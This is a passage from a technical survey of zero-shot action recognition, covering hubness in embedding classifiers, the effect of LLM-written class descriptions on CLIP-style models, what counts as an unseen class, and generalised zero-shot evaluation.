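Zellers and Choi single out hubness as a weakness of their classifier, which predicts a few labels, such as "buy", far too often. They describe these labels as closely matching the signatures of training examples, and note that Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni observed the same problem with word embeddings in *Hubness and Pollution* (2015).

The problem is easiest to see in a system that turns each image into a vector $q$ and chooses the label with the nearest vector $y$. Let $\mu$ be the average vector over all images. The squared distance between image and label is

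$$\|q-y\|^2 = \|q-\mu\|^2 - 2(q-\mu)\cdot(y-\mu) + \|y-\mu\|^2 .$$

The term $\|q-\mu\|^2$ is the same for every label, so it does not affect the choice. The middle term contains the evidence from the image, and it favours labels that lie in the same direction from the average as the image does. The last term does not depend on the image, and it favours labels near the average on every photograph.

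In two dimensions, 96 labels can cover the space fairly well, so most image vectors have a label close by and the head start matters little. In 300 dimensions, the same labels leave nearly all the space empty. Every label is then far from the image and at a similar distance, so a small head start often determines which one is nearest. As a result, a label near the average can become the nearest match for many images that have little to do with it.

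Regression makes this worse. When several answers are plausible, a system trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting their average. If an image could show either drinking or pouring, the best prediction is a vector between the two. The predicted vectors therefore stay closer to the overall average than the true word vectors do. With ordinary least squares, if the image features explain 16% of the variation in the word vectors, the predictions spread only 0.4 times as far from the average (the square root of 0.16). In the formula, this reduces the evidence from the image to 0.4 times its former size and leaves the head start unchanged.

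Many systems compare vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not their lengths. Hubs can still arise if all the vectors share a large common part. Suppose the average verb vector is (1, 0, 0), "climb" is (1, 1, 0), "swig" is (1, 0, 1), and "rub" is (1, 0.2, 0.2). The leading 1 is the common part, and "rub" is close to the average. For a photograph of climbing, the similarities are as follows.

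| Vector predicted from the image | climb | rub | swig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Shrunk towards the average, (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Shrunk, with the common part removed, (0.4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, the prediction still points from the average exactly towards "climb", but the nearest label is "rub". By symmetry, a photograph of swigging also gets the label "rub". Removing the common part from the image and label vectors gives the right label in both cases.

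Zellers and Choi's classifier adds up scores instead of measuring distances, but it can also be biased towards some labels. An unseen verb whose row resembles the rows of many seen verbs will score well on a wide range of images. Training compares only the seen verbs, so it never directly corrects a score that is too high for an unseen verb such as "buy".

Alsunaidi counted hubs in his regression system's predictions on imSitu, in a test where all 463 verbs had training images. The system predicted "rubbing" 1,308 times, although only 68 test images had that label. It predicted "putting" 786 times for 97 images, and it never predicted 38 of the verbs. The number of training images for a verb did not explain this, because it had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the system predicted that verb.

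The word vectors partly explain why the system predicted some verbs so often. Alsunaidi listed the five nearest verbs to each verb in the embedding space. On average, a verb appears in five of these lists, but "rubbing" appeared in 35, "flinging" in 25 and "putting" in 24. All three were also among the four verbs the system predicted most often. However, "talking" was the third most predicted verb without being among the five most frequent neighbours, while "pulling" and "squeezing" were frequent neighbours but not among the ten most predicted verbs.

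The images probably contribute as well. "Rubbing" has no characteristic object, and Alsunaidi's image encoder had learned only from photographs of objects. He suspects it could not tell many facial expressions and contact actions apart, and the system labelled a large share of them "rubbing" as a result. It often confused verbs such as "yawning", "winking" and "tickling" with "rubbing".

### Remedies

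Zellers and Choi tried a ranking loss like the one in DeViSE, but found no way to reduce hubness that also improved accuracy. DeViSE was slightly less accurate than their GloVe version, which uses cross-entropy. Neither loss can directly penalise a model for predicting a label too often if that label is absent from training.

Alsunaidi changed the word vectors instead, with a technique that Mu and Viswanath published in 2018. It subtracts the average vector and then removes the directions in which the vectors vary most. These directions may reflect properties that don't help to tell actions apart, such as how common a word is. He calculated the average and the directions from three sets of words and tried removing 1, 3, 10 or 20 directions. The table compares some of the results with those of other changes to the vectors, averaged over his seven groups of unseen verbs.

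| Word vectors | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.92 | 41.39 |
| Average over all forms of the verb | 20.21 | 44.75 |
| 10 directions removed, calculated from about 5,000 verbs | 20.89 | 44.90 |
| 10 directions removed, calculated from the 463 imSitu verbs | 13.68 | 29.25 |
| 10 directions removed, calculated from the whole vocabulary | 18.16 | 41.68 |
| Random vectors | 1.65 | 7.51 |

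The choice of words matters because the technique can also remove meaning. Among only 463 verbs, the directions with the most variation probably include the differences between kinds of action. Removing ten of these directions made the verbs less similar to one another but lowered accuracy. Random vectors are an extreme case, with an average similarity of 0.17 to the nearest neighbour, compared with 0.52 for the real vectors. They raised top-1 accuracy from 32.48% to 36.54% when all verbs had training images, but performed no better than chance on unseen verbs. Spacing the labels out can therefore help when a system has learned from images of every verb, but recognising an unseen verb depends on its similarity to seen ones.

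On Zellers and Choi's 96 verbs, removing ten directions calculated from the 5,000 verbs gave 22.08% top-1 and 43.74% top-5 accuracy. This beats their best result without using any attributes. The top-1 gain over Alsunaidi's unprocessed vectors was 5.23 points, about ten times what GloVe gained from gold attributes, so improving the word vectors helped far more than adding 24 attributes.

The size of the gain is less certain. The same change added only 2.97 points on average over the seven groups, which again shows how much a result can depend on one split. This version was also the best of twelve on test groups that cover most of imSitu's verbs, so selection may have inflated its score a little. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that hubness was the cause, because removing the common directions may also have helped by discarding information unrelated to what an action looks like.

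One can also use the test images to correct over-prediction. If a system chooses "buy" for 600 of 4,800 photographs when each verb should have about 50, one can lower the score for "buy" until the number looks reasonable. This method is transductive, meaning that it needs a whole batch of unlabelled test images, and it also requires some idea of how common each activity is. It would suit imSitu, where the verbs have similar numbers of images, better than everyday video, where a large share of the clips may show people buying things.

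## Written descriptions in models trained on image–text pairs

Word embeddings come from text alone, so Zellers and Choi had to train their model on labelled photographs of 379 verbs to connect verbs with images. Vision-language models learn this connection from captions instead. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online.

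CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector $v$, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector $t$ of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and in a different direction from the vectors of other captions. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

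$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To recognise a verb, the system compares the photograph with "a photo of swigging", "a photo of climbing" and so on, and chooses the most similar phrase. It needs no labelled images of any verb. But CLIP's training data may well have included captioned pictures of swigging, so calling a verb "unseen" is a weaker claim here than it was for Zellers and Choi.

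### How a description enters the score

A class can have several sentences instead of one. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is then the average similarity over its set of sentences $D_c$:

$$S(x,c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d \in D_c} \cos(v_x, t_d).$$

Suppose a photograph shows a woman pushing a trolley between supermarket shelves. Matched against the class names alone, it scores 0.26 for "buying" and 0.25 for "shopping". A language model has described shopping as "pushing a shopping cart or carrying a basket" and as looking around for goods, and these phrases score 0.30 and 0.26. Its phrases for buying, which mention handing over money and a seller at a till, score 0.20 and 0.22. If the name score and the average description score count equally, "shopping" gets 0.265 and "buying" gets 0.235, so adding the descriptions changes the answer from "buying" to the correct class, "shopping".

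If all the text vectors have length 1, averaging the similarities is the same as comparing the image with the average of the text vectors. Each class therefore still has one row of numbers, calculated in advance, as in Zellers and Choi's classifier. A language model writes the descriptions used to calculate the row, so nobody has to annotate the verbs. Nobody has to choose a list of attributes that suits every verb either, so the description of "shopping" can include a trolley even if no other verb's does. CLIP can already compare an image with any phrase, so there are no attribute weights to learn from seen verbs.

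Written descriptions also lose some of the attribute table's information about what is absent, because they mostly list what is present. In the table, an entry of −1 let the absence of a second person count in favour of "swig" and against "hug". Descriptions can also list things that many classes share, which don't help tell those classes apart.

### The 504 verbs of imSitu

Lei, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Beyond Classes*, 2024) tested this approach on the 25,200 test images of imSitu, with all 504 verbs as candidates and no training on imSitu. They asked GPT-3.5 for the useful visual features of each verb, then combined the verb's name with the descriptions much as in the example above. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for four versions of CLIP's image encoder.

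| Image encoder | Names only | Names and descriptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (the default) | 30.18 | 32.41 | 2.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 32.68 | 35.11 | 2.43 |
| ViT-L/14 | 38.69 | 42.00 | 3.31 |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 40.04 | 42.63 | 2.59 |

Descriptions helped every encoder. With the default encoder, the net gain was 562 images, far too many to be explained by the chance selection of photographs. But switching from the default encoder to the largest one, still using only names, added 9.86 points, over four times as much as adding descriptions to the default encoder.

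Most of the gain from text came from a plain average of the descriptions, which reached 32.13%. The last 0.28 points came with a weighting scheme that favours descriptions specific to a few verbs. Since a zero-shot system has no labelled images for judging this, Lei and colleagues had the language model write imaginary scenes for each verb and compared the descriptions with those. They used entropy to measure how evenly each description matched the scenes of all 504 verbs, and gave the description a weight proportional to $e^{1/\text{entropy}}$. This formula gives descriptions nearly equal weights. A description that matched every verb equally would have the maximum entropy, 6.22 (the natural logarithm of 504). If its similarities to the scenes were instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, its entropy would still be about 6.21, and its weight would be less than 0.1% higher. The weights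 are therefore unlikely to explain the 0.28 points.

Other kinds of added text helped much less. A template sentence naming the participants, such as a buyer, goods and a seller, reached 30.59%. An earlier method in which a language model describes each participant reached 30.17%, no better than names alone.

The 42.63% is not directly comparable with the 18.15% that Zellers and Choi reached in 2017, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. Lei and colleagues' system had the harder test, choosing among 504 verbs rather than 96. But CLIP had been trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, while the older system's image encoder had been trained only on labelled photographs. The encoders also differ in scale and design, so even testing both systems on the same verbs would not isolate the effect of the text. Running CLIP on Zellers and Choi's 96 verbs, first with names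 and then with descriptions, would at least remove the difference in verbs.

imSitu's supervised baseline is a fairer comparison because it also chose among all 504 verbs. It scored 36.76%, and the largest version of CLIP beat that with the verbs' names alone.

### Longer texts for videos

Researchers working on video used written descriptions before they adopted CLIP. In *Elaborative Rehearsal for Zero-shot Action Recognition*, Chen and Huang (2021) trained a system on the 400 activities of Kinetics-400, a large collection of web videos, and tested it on 160 activities added in the later Kinetics-600. They collected sentences about each activity from Wikipedia and dictionaries. Annotators then selected and edited the best ones, which took under 20 seconds per activity and produced descriptions averaging 36 words.

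The full system reached 42.1% top-1 accuracy, compared with 26.5% for a basic version that used GloVe vectors of the class names. Replacing the names with edited descriptions raised accuracy to 31.0%, which accounts for only 4.5 of the 15.6 points gained. An extra training objective, which taught the system to match videos with definitions of the objects in them, added 6.1 points, and including recognised objects in the video features added the other 5.0.

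The 4.5-point difference also reflects a change of text encoder. Chen and Huang encoded the descriptions with BERT, a pretrained language model that reads whole sentences, but used GloVe for the names because BERT handled short names badly. When they averaged GloVe vectors over the edited descriptions instead, accuracy was 25.3%, slightly below the result for names, so the descriptions helped only when encoded with BERT.

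Editing the text also raised the score by between 5 and 9 points. With BERT, unedited Wikipedia text scored 25.8% and unedited dictionary text 22.3%. However, the annotators saw a few example videos of each activity while they edited. In Kinetics, "fidgeting" means playing with a fidget spinner, which a person could learn from the videos but not from a dictionary. The edited text therefore contains some visual knowledge of the unseen classes, even though the system has no videos of them.

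Gowda and Sevilla-Lara (2023), in *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, replaced these short definitions with instructions for each action, taken mainly from the how-to website WikiHow. People again cleaned the text, leaving 10 to 14 sentences per action. The steps mention the equipment and setting. The nearest neighbour of "hammer throw" was "hammering" with Chen and Huang's definitions, because the definition explained the tool, but "shot put" with the longer texts.

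Their experiments are useful because they change only the class text within each model. The table shows the results for two adaptations of CLIP to video, on UCF101 and HMDB51, a collection of 51 actions from films and web videos. Half of the actions in each collection were unseen.

| Model and collection | Word vectors of the name | Chen and Huang's definitions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-CLIP, UCF101 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
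| ActionCLIP, UCF101 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| X-CLIP, HMDB51 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| ActionCLIP, HMDB51 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 48.8 |

On UCF101, the same change of text adds 13.5 points in ActionCLIP but 3.7 in X-CLIP, so the gain from descriptions varies by model. The first column is also a weak baseline, because averaging the word vectors in a label places "pommel horse", a piece of gymnastics equipment, near "horse riding". Stories score between 1.6 and 7.5 points higher than definitions, which are also full sentences.

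Gowda and Sevilla-Lara acknowledge that some of the text describes things a camera could not record, such as memorising lines for "acting in play". They believe that such sentences still help by making the classes more distinct. If so, part of the benefit depends little on what the action looks like.

### Small gains over strong video models

By October 2025, accuracy on these collections was much higher. *Enhancing Spatio-Temporal Zero-shot Action Recognition with Language-driven Description Attributes* reports 81.0% on UCF101 and 53.1% on HMDB51. The method uses GPT-3 to pick about eight keywords for each action from Chen and Huang's edited descriptions, then adds those keywords to the class name. It also fine-tunes half of CLIP's image encoder on Kinetics-400 and adds a module that matches words to parts of each frame.

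These results are only 0.2 and 0.3 points above those of BIKE, an earlier model with the same encoder, and the differences are smaller than the spread between test splits. The effect of the keywords is clearer in a test with a smaller encoder, where accuracy on UCF101 was 72.5% without keywords, 78.2% with two and 78.8% with eight.

That suggests a gain of 6.3 points, nearly all of it from the first two words. But a baseline without the new module scored 76.3%, higher than the system with the module and no keywords, perhaps because the module works badly without the words it was built to match. The complete system beats the baseline by 2.5 points, which is a more cautious estimate of the combined effect of the keywords and the module.

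*Novel Semantic Prompting for Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, from March 2026, uses Gowda and Sevilla-Lara's texts with CLIP and reports 80.4% on UCF101 and 53.9% on HMDB51. Its central claim is that rich descriptions provide a strong signal without changes to the model. The results do not test this, because they include no version of the same system that uses only class names. TP-CLIP, which adapts CLIP to the order of frames instead of enriching the text, did slightly better on both collections (81.1% and 54.1%). According to the abstract, the method adds no learned parameters, but the method section describes two matrices trained on the seen classes.

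### Actions as ordered steps

Averaging over sentences ignores their order. *ActAlign* (Aghdam, Hu and Ommer, 2025) uses GPT-4o to break each action into a sequence of sub-actions, then looks for the best match between that sequence and the frames of a video. It uses SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP, without further training.

The matching algorithm, dynamic time warping, may stretch or compress the steps but not reorder them. If $A_{k,t}$ is the match between step $k$ and frame $t$, the best total up to that point is

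$$D_{k,t} = A_{k,t} + \max\{D_{k,t-1},\; D_{k-1,t},\; D_{k-1,t-1}\}.$$

The three options are to stay on the same step in the next frame, to start the next step in the same frame, or to advance both. The action's score is the final total divided by the number of matches along the path. Suppose a basketball clip has four frames with these values:

| Step | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
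| Player runs to the basket | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Player swings the ball in a circle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The best path for "run, then swing" has five matches that add up to 3.3, giving a score of 0.66. The best path for "swing, then run" adds up to 2.0, giving a score of 0.40. A plain average over all frames and both sentences is 0.46 in either order. Kim and colleagues' DASZL used the same principle with hand-written patterns, whereas here a language model supplies the steps.

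On ActionAtlas, a multiple-choice test of closely related sports moves, the method scored 30.5%, about 7 points above SigLIP with class names and averaged frames. People scored 61.6%. The 7-point gain reflects several changes, because besides using steps and aligning them, Aghdam and colleagues put every step into a sentence that repeats the name of the action and adds the name of the sport. Averaging those sentences without regard to order would show how much the text contributed and how much the alignment did.

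*VideoTED* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses sub-actions only during training. For each training video, a model writes a tree with the activity at the root, sub-actions and their relations on the branches, and visible observations at the leaves. These trees guide the further training of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers in words. At test time, Qwen2.5-VL gets only the video and the question, with no descriptions of the unseen activities, so any benefit must come from a better general ability to analyse actions.

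The hardest test was Something-Something V2, a set of clips of people handling objects. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on activities seen in training and on new ones, so it is high only if both accuracies are high. It rose from 13.2% to 18.4%. Reinforcement learning without trees, which rewards the model for correct final answers, reached 15.7%, so the trees account for 2.7 of the 5.2 points gained.

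Zhu and colleagues also flattened the trees into plain text with the same evidence, and the score fell to 12.4%, which they take as support for the tree structure. But the score fell further, to 11.3%, when they kept the trees and stopped updating the copy of the model that serves as a teacher during training. Since the score is also sensitive to training details like this one, a large drop after one change is weak evidence about the structure of the text.

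### Random words in place of descriptions

These comparisons do not show why extra text helps. The obvious explanation is that it describes what the class looks like. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on photographs of objects, animals, food, places and textures, and on satellite images. They took an earlier method that adds descriptions from GPT-3 to each class name, so that CLIP receives, for example, "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

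| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for all classes | 58.16 |
| The class's own descriptions with the words scrambled | 57.55 |
| The descriptions of a different class | 55.03 |

Random text gave the same average gain as real descriptions, and Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging. The text encoder's vector for "a photo of a waffle" depends partly on incidental details of the wording. Averaging the vectors for thirty versions with different endings reduces the effect of those details and gives a better estimate of what "waffle" contributes. Adding random noise to the finished vector instead of varying the text did not help, which fits this explanation, because such noise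 averages out to leave the original vector.

The bottom row shows that the added text affects CLIP's predictions, since descriptions of the wrong class pushed accuracy below that of plain CLIP. This is probably because they move each class's vector in a different wrong direction, whereas text shared by all classes moves every vector in much the same way and so has little effect on their ranking. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 43.29% to 33.63%, but accuracy on birds was almost the same with the right descriptions (52.47%) as with the wrong ones (52.52%).

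The tie is also specific to one encoder. With two others, real descriptions were slightly ahead, by 0.19 and 0.57 points. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to prompts that already contained random words and a general category such as "food" also raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%.

### When the meaning does help

In the random-word experiment, every sentence contained the class name, so averaging the sentences could improve results by refining how the name was represented. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) removed this effect in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* by using the name in only one sentence and leaving it out of the descriptions. They also varied the weight of the name relative to the descriptions and reported the best result for each method.

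Descriptions assigned to classes at random did almost as well as the correct ones. Over seven datasets, random assignment averaged 50.7% and correct assignment 51.2%, against 50.6% for plain CLIP. Random descriptions could do little harm in this test, because a large enough weight on the class name makes them irrelevant. It is more telling that the correct ones added only about half a point.

When Ma and colleagues left out the class names and used only descriptions, correct descriptions reached 11.65% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Randomly assigned ones reached 0.08%, which is no better than guessing. CLIP can therefore use the meaning of the descriptions, but they are much less informative than the name, which alone gives about 62%.

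Better descriptions can add more. For each image, Ma and colleagues took the three most likely classes and selected the five descriptions that best separated each class from the other two. This raised the average to 54.0%. Selecting in the same way from a random pool gave 51.7%, so most of the improvement depended on having real descriptions to choose from. But the selection uses labelled images of the test classes, which a zero-shot system doesn't have. The phrases chosen for a crosshatched texture also include "stretchy and flexible", which suggests that the procedure sometimes picks text that happens to match the images but doesn't describe the class.

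Adding a general category is a simpler way to clarify a label's meaning, and it needs no images. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 what the classes in each dataset had in common and added the answer to the prompt. This makes it clear, for example, that "boxer" refers to a breed rather than an athlete. Without any random words or descriptions, the category raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than the detailed descriptions gave. Action labels such as "swing" are also ambiguous, so naming the sport, as Aghdam and colleagues' sentences do, may help for the same reason.

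### What is known for actions

None of those datasets consists of actions, and none of the action experiments above used random words as a control. It is therefore unknown how much of their gains random words would also produce, but the objection applies more strongly to some of the designs than to others.

The objection applies most to Aghdam and colleagues' method, which repeats the name of the action in every sentence. Part of its 7-point gain could come from averaging over different wordings. The objection applies less to Lei and colleagues' result on the 504 verbs. Some of the descriptions they print, such as "books or notes displayed" for "studying", do not contain the verb, so averaging them cannot refine the verb's vector in the way Roth and colleagues describe. Others do contain it, such as the one that mentions a shopping cart for "shopping", so the objection still partly applies.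 Extra words are also not enough by themselves, since two kinds of text did not improve much on names.

Chen and Huang's comparison of edited and unedited text is the best evidence that the content of a description matters for recognising actions. With the same text encoder and training, edited text scored 5.2 points higher than unedited Wikipedia text and 8.7 points higher than dictionary text. Random words might match the edited text, but that seems unlikely given how much harm irrelevant sentences did. The October 2025 keyword result is harder to judge. Two keywords brought most of the benefit, but the module needs some words as input, and nobody has shown that two arbitrary words would not have done the same.

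The control would take little compute on imSitu, because Lei and colleagues' method involves no training. It would score the same 25,200 images with the verb's own descriptions, with those of another verb, and with random words of the same length, each with and without the verb repeated in every sentence. If the verb's own descriptions kept their lead of about two points both with and without the repeated verb, averaging could not explain that lead.

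## When a test activity counts as unseen

Whether CLIP has already "seen" swigging depends on what counts as seeing it. Zero-shot tests had this problem before CLIP existed. In a typical experiment on UCF101, researchers train on about half of the classes and test on the other half, using a video encoder already trained on Kinetics-400. If the class "typing" falls in the test half, they report it as unseen. But Kinetics-400 has a class called "using computer", and many of UCF101's typing videos show people using computers.

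"Unseen" can mean at least four things, and they give different answers for typing:

| Typing is unseen if the training data had... | Encoder trained on Kinetics-400 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| no labelled examples called "typing" | Unseen | Unseen |
| no labelled examples of typing under another name | Seen, as "using computer" | Unseen |
| no examples of typing at all, including in pretraining | Seen | Almost certainly seen |
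| no image–text pair that mentions typing | Unseen | Almost certainly seen |

CLIP passes the first two tests only because it was trained on captions instead of class labels, and the Kinetics encoder would fail the last test if it had been trained on captions. Removing "using computer" from Kinetics would make typing unseen under the second test but perhaps not under the third, because videos with other labels can also show people typing. A model can train on text about typing, without images, and typing still counts as unseen under every test.

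### How much shared classes raise accuracy

In *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) looked for overlaps between Kinetics-400 and three datasets used for zero-shot tests. They compared the meanings of the labels using vectors for whole phrases, and compared the appearance of the classes by running a Kinetics classifier on the test videos and noting which labels it gave. The comparison by appearance matched "typing" with "using computer", a pair that a search for similar names can miss.

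A UCF101 class also counted as seen if Kinetics had a broader or narrower version of it. Kinetics has "playing cricket", so "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling" counted as seen. "Pizza tossing" still counted as unseen, because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics videos of "making pizza".

By this standard, Kinetics-400 covers 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101, 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of the 16 in Olympic Sports. If researchers choose 50 UCF101 classes at random as the unseen ones, about 35 will overlap with Kinetics-400 on average.

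The TruZe split (for "true zero-shot") puts every overlapping class in the seen set. This leaves 31 unseen classes in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51, but too few in Olympic Sports for a useful test. Gowda and colleagues ran six methods on TruZe and on ten random splits of the same sizes. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Method | UCF101, random | UCF101, TruZe | HMDB51, random | HMDB51, TruZe |
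|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latem | 21.4 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| SYNC | 22.1 | 15.3 | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| BiDiLEL | 21.3 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| OD | 28.4 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| E2E | 46.6 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| CLASTER | 47.1 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 33.2 |

Every method did worse on TruZe, by 1.1 to 6.8 points on UCF101 and 1.7 to 8.9 on HMDB51. Gowda and colleagues attribute the drop to the overlap with Kinetics, but their controls suggest this is only part of the explanation. They included Latem, SYNC and BiDiLEL because they can use hand-designed motion features, which involve no pretraining and so cannot leak information from Kinetics. Yet all three lost at least 5.6 points on UCF101, more than any other method.

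The TruZe test classes therefore seem to be harder in themselves. Activities missing from a collection as broad as Kinetics may tend to be unusual, like pizza tossing, with few similar activities among the seen classes. E2E provides a different control because it was trained on Kinetics with the overlapping classes removed. It lost very little, perhaps because it had learned from hundreds of other Kinetics classes and depended less on which UCF101 classes were seen.

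Keeping the test classes the same and changing the pretraining data gives a clearer measurement. In *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained the same network from random starting weights on each of three versions of Kinetics, then tested it on random halves of the UCF101 classes.

| Training classes | Overlapping classes removed? | Top-1 | Top-5 |
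|---|---|---|---|
| 664 of the 700 in Kinetics-700 | Yes | 58.7 | 75.9 |
| All 400 in Kinetics-400 | No | 61.1 | 79.2 |
| All 700 in Kinetics-700 | No | 69.2 | 83.8 |

The number of training classes changes along with the overlap, but it can hardly explain these results. Going from 664 classes to 700 adds only 5% more classes, all with names that closely match test activities, yet top-1 accuracy rises by 10.5 points. The network trained on 400 classes also beat the one trained on 664, but only by 2.4 points. This is weaker evidence because the difference is smaller than the typical variation between random halves of UCF101.

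Overlap may have raised even the 58.7% figure. Lin and colleagues filtered classes by name similarity and removed only 36 for UCF101 and HMDB51 together, whereas Gowda and colleagues found 99 classes in the two collections that overlap with Kinetics-400 alone. Part of this gap may arise because one Kinetics class can cover several test classes, as with cricket, but a filter based on names could also easily miss an overlapping class such as "using computer".

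### How often activities occur in captioned images

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) instead counts how often 4,029 concepts, including the activities in UCF101, occur in public collections of image–text pairs, the largest of which has about 400 million pairs. An image counts towards "brushing teeth" only if its caption contains both words and an image-tagging model finds the activity in the picture.

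They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same collections. On average over 17 classification datasets, accuracy on a concept rose in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n .$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore raises accuracy by about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 captioned images of an activity added 5 points, the next 5 points would take 9,000 more images, and the 5 after that another 90,000.

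Common concepts might score well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained on a set of 200 million images, minus the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell considerably, but more common concepts still scored higher. The same was true of models trained only on computer-generated images and captions, which have a different mix of concepts.

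The 290 rarest concepts in their study include two UCF101 activities, pizza tossing and cricket bowling. CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate on these rare concepts than on ImageNet. An activity's exposure depends on the source of the training data. For example, cricket bowling counts as seen for an encoder trained on Kinetics, but few captioned web images show it.

UCF101 is only one of the 17 datasets, and most of the others contain objects or scenes, so the average doesn't show how strongly frequency matters for activities. The counting method could also miss activities described in other words. A photograph captioned "writing an email on my laptop" would not count towards "typing", although a model could learn from it what typing looks like. For models trained on web data, an estimate of how often an activity appears in that data would still be more informative than calling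 it seen or unseen.

### Keeping the seen labels among the candidates

The standard test leaves seen labels out of the possible answers, but a system in use would be given videos of both familiar and new activities. Generalised zero-shot recognition therefore tests on videos from seen and unseen classes and allows every label as an answer.

When seen labels are also candidates, systems tend to choose them. Suppose "drink" is seen and "swig" is unseen, and a clip of swigging scores 0.62 for "drink" and 0.58 for "swig". Training has raised the score of "drink" on many similar clips but has never raised that of "swig". The system gets the clip right only when "drink" is not a candidate.

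Training a model further on seen classes can make this imbalance worse. *Unseen No More* (2024) gives an example from recognising how people interact with objects, where "unseen" means a new combination of a verb and an object. Adding a trainable module to CLIP raised accuracy on seen combinations from 24.54% to 34.35%, but raised it on unseen ones only from 26.83% to 27.63%.

A common correction subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class:

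$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\;\big[s_y(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}(y \in \mathcal{Y}_s)\big],$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the score of label $y$ for input $x$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for seen classes and 0 for unseen ones. With $\gamma = 0.1$, "drink" falls to 0.52 and the system correctly answers "swig". But a clip of ordinary drinking that scores 0.66 for "drink" and 0.58 for "swig" now gets the wrong label, because "drink" falls to 0.56. The correction exchanges accuracy on seen classes for accuracy on unseen ones. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning The Seen and Unseen* (2020) calls it an effective remedy but argues for reducing the bias during training, by learning from both sets of classes together.

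Researchers also generate artificial training data for the unseen classes. *A Generative Approach to Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Action Recognition* creates 200 feature vectors for each unseen class and trains an ordinary classifier on these and real examples of the seen classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Generalized Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2019) uses artificial features to train a detector that first decides whether a video belongs to a seen or unseen class. This approach improved on an earlier method by 7.0 points on Olympic Sports, 3.4 on HMDB51 and 4.9 on UCF101.

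The usual score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes, $S$, and on unseen classes, $U$:

$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}.$$

A system that scores 80% on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 45% but a harmonic mean of only 17.8%, so a system cannot get a high harmonic mean by ignoring the unseen classes.

Gowda and colleagues also ran this test on TruZe. OD is the detector method just described, and WGAN is another method that generates artificial features.

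| Method | Collection | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | UCF101 | 75.6 | 23.9 | 36.3 |
| OD | UCF101 | 78.4 | 29.1 | 42.4 |
| CLASTER | UCF101 | 70.6 | 35.6 | 47.3 |
| WGAN | HMDB51 | 63.2 | 21.3 | 31.8 |
| OD | HMDB51 | 62.8 | 24.7 | 35.5 |
| CLASTER | HMDB51 | 53.1 | 38.4 | 44.5 |

Accuracy on UCF101 is two to three times as high for seen classes as for unseen ones, even with methods designed to reduce the bias. All six harmonic means were 1.2 to 7.6 points higher on random splits.

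Subtracting these figures from the earlier TruZe results does not show how much the extra labels reduce accuracy. CLASTER scores 38.4% on the unseen classes of HMDB51 here, but only 33.2% in the test without seen labels. Adding wrong answers to the list of candidates cannot make a system more accurate, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

### Recordings of body joints

Recordings of body joints avoid much of the uncertainty about pretraining. A depth camera estimates the positions of 25 joints in each frame, and the recognition system receives only those coordinates, with no information about objects, clothing or scenery. NTU-60, a standard collection, has 56,880 recordings of 60 everyday actions by 40 people. NTU-120 extends it to 114,480 recordings of 120 actions by 106 people, and PKU-MMD has about 20,000 recordings of 51 actions.

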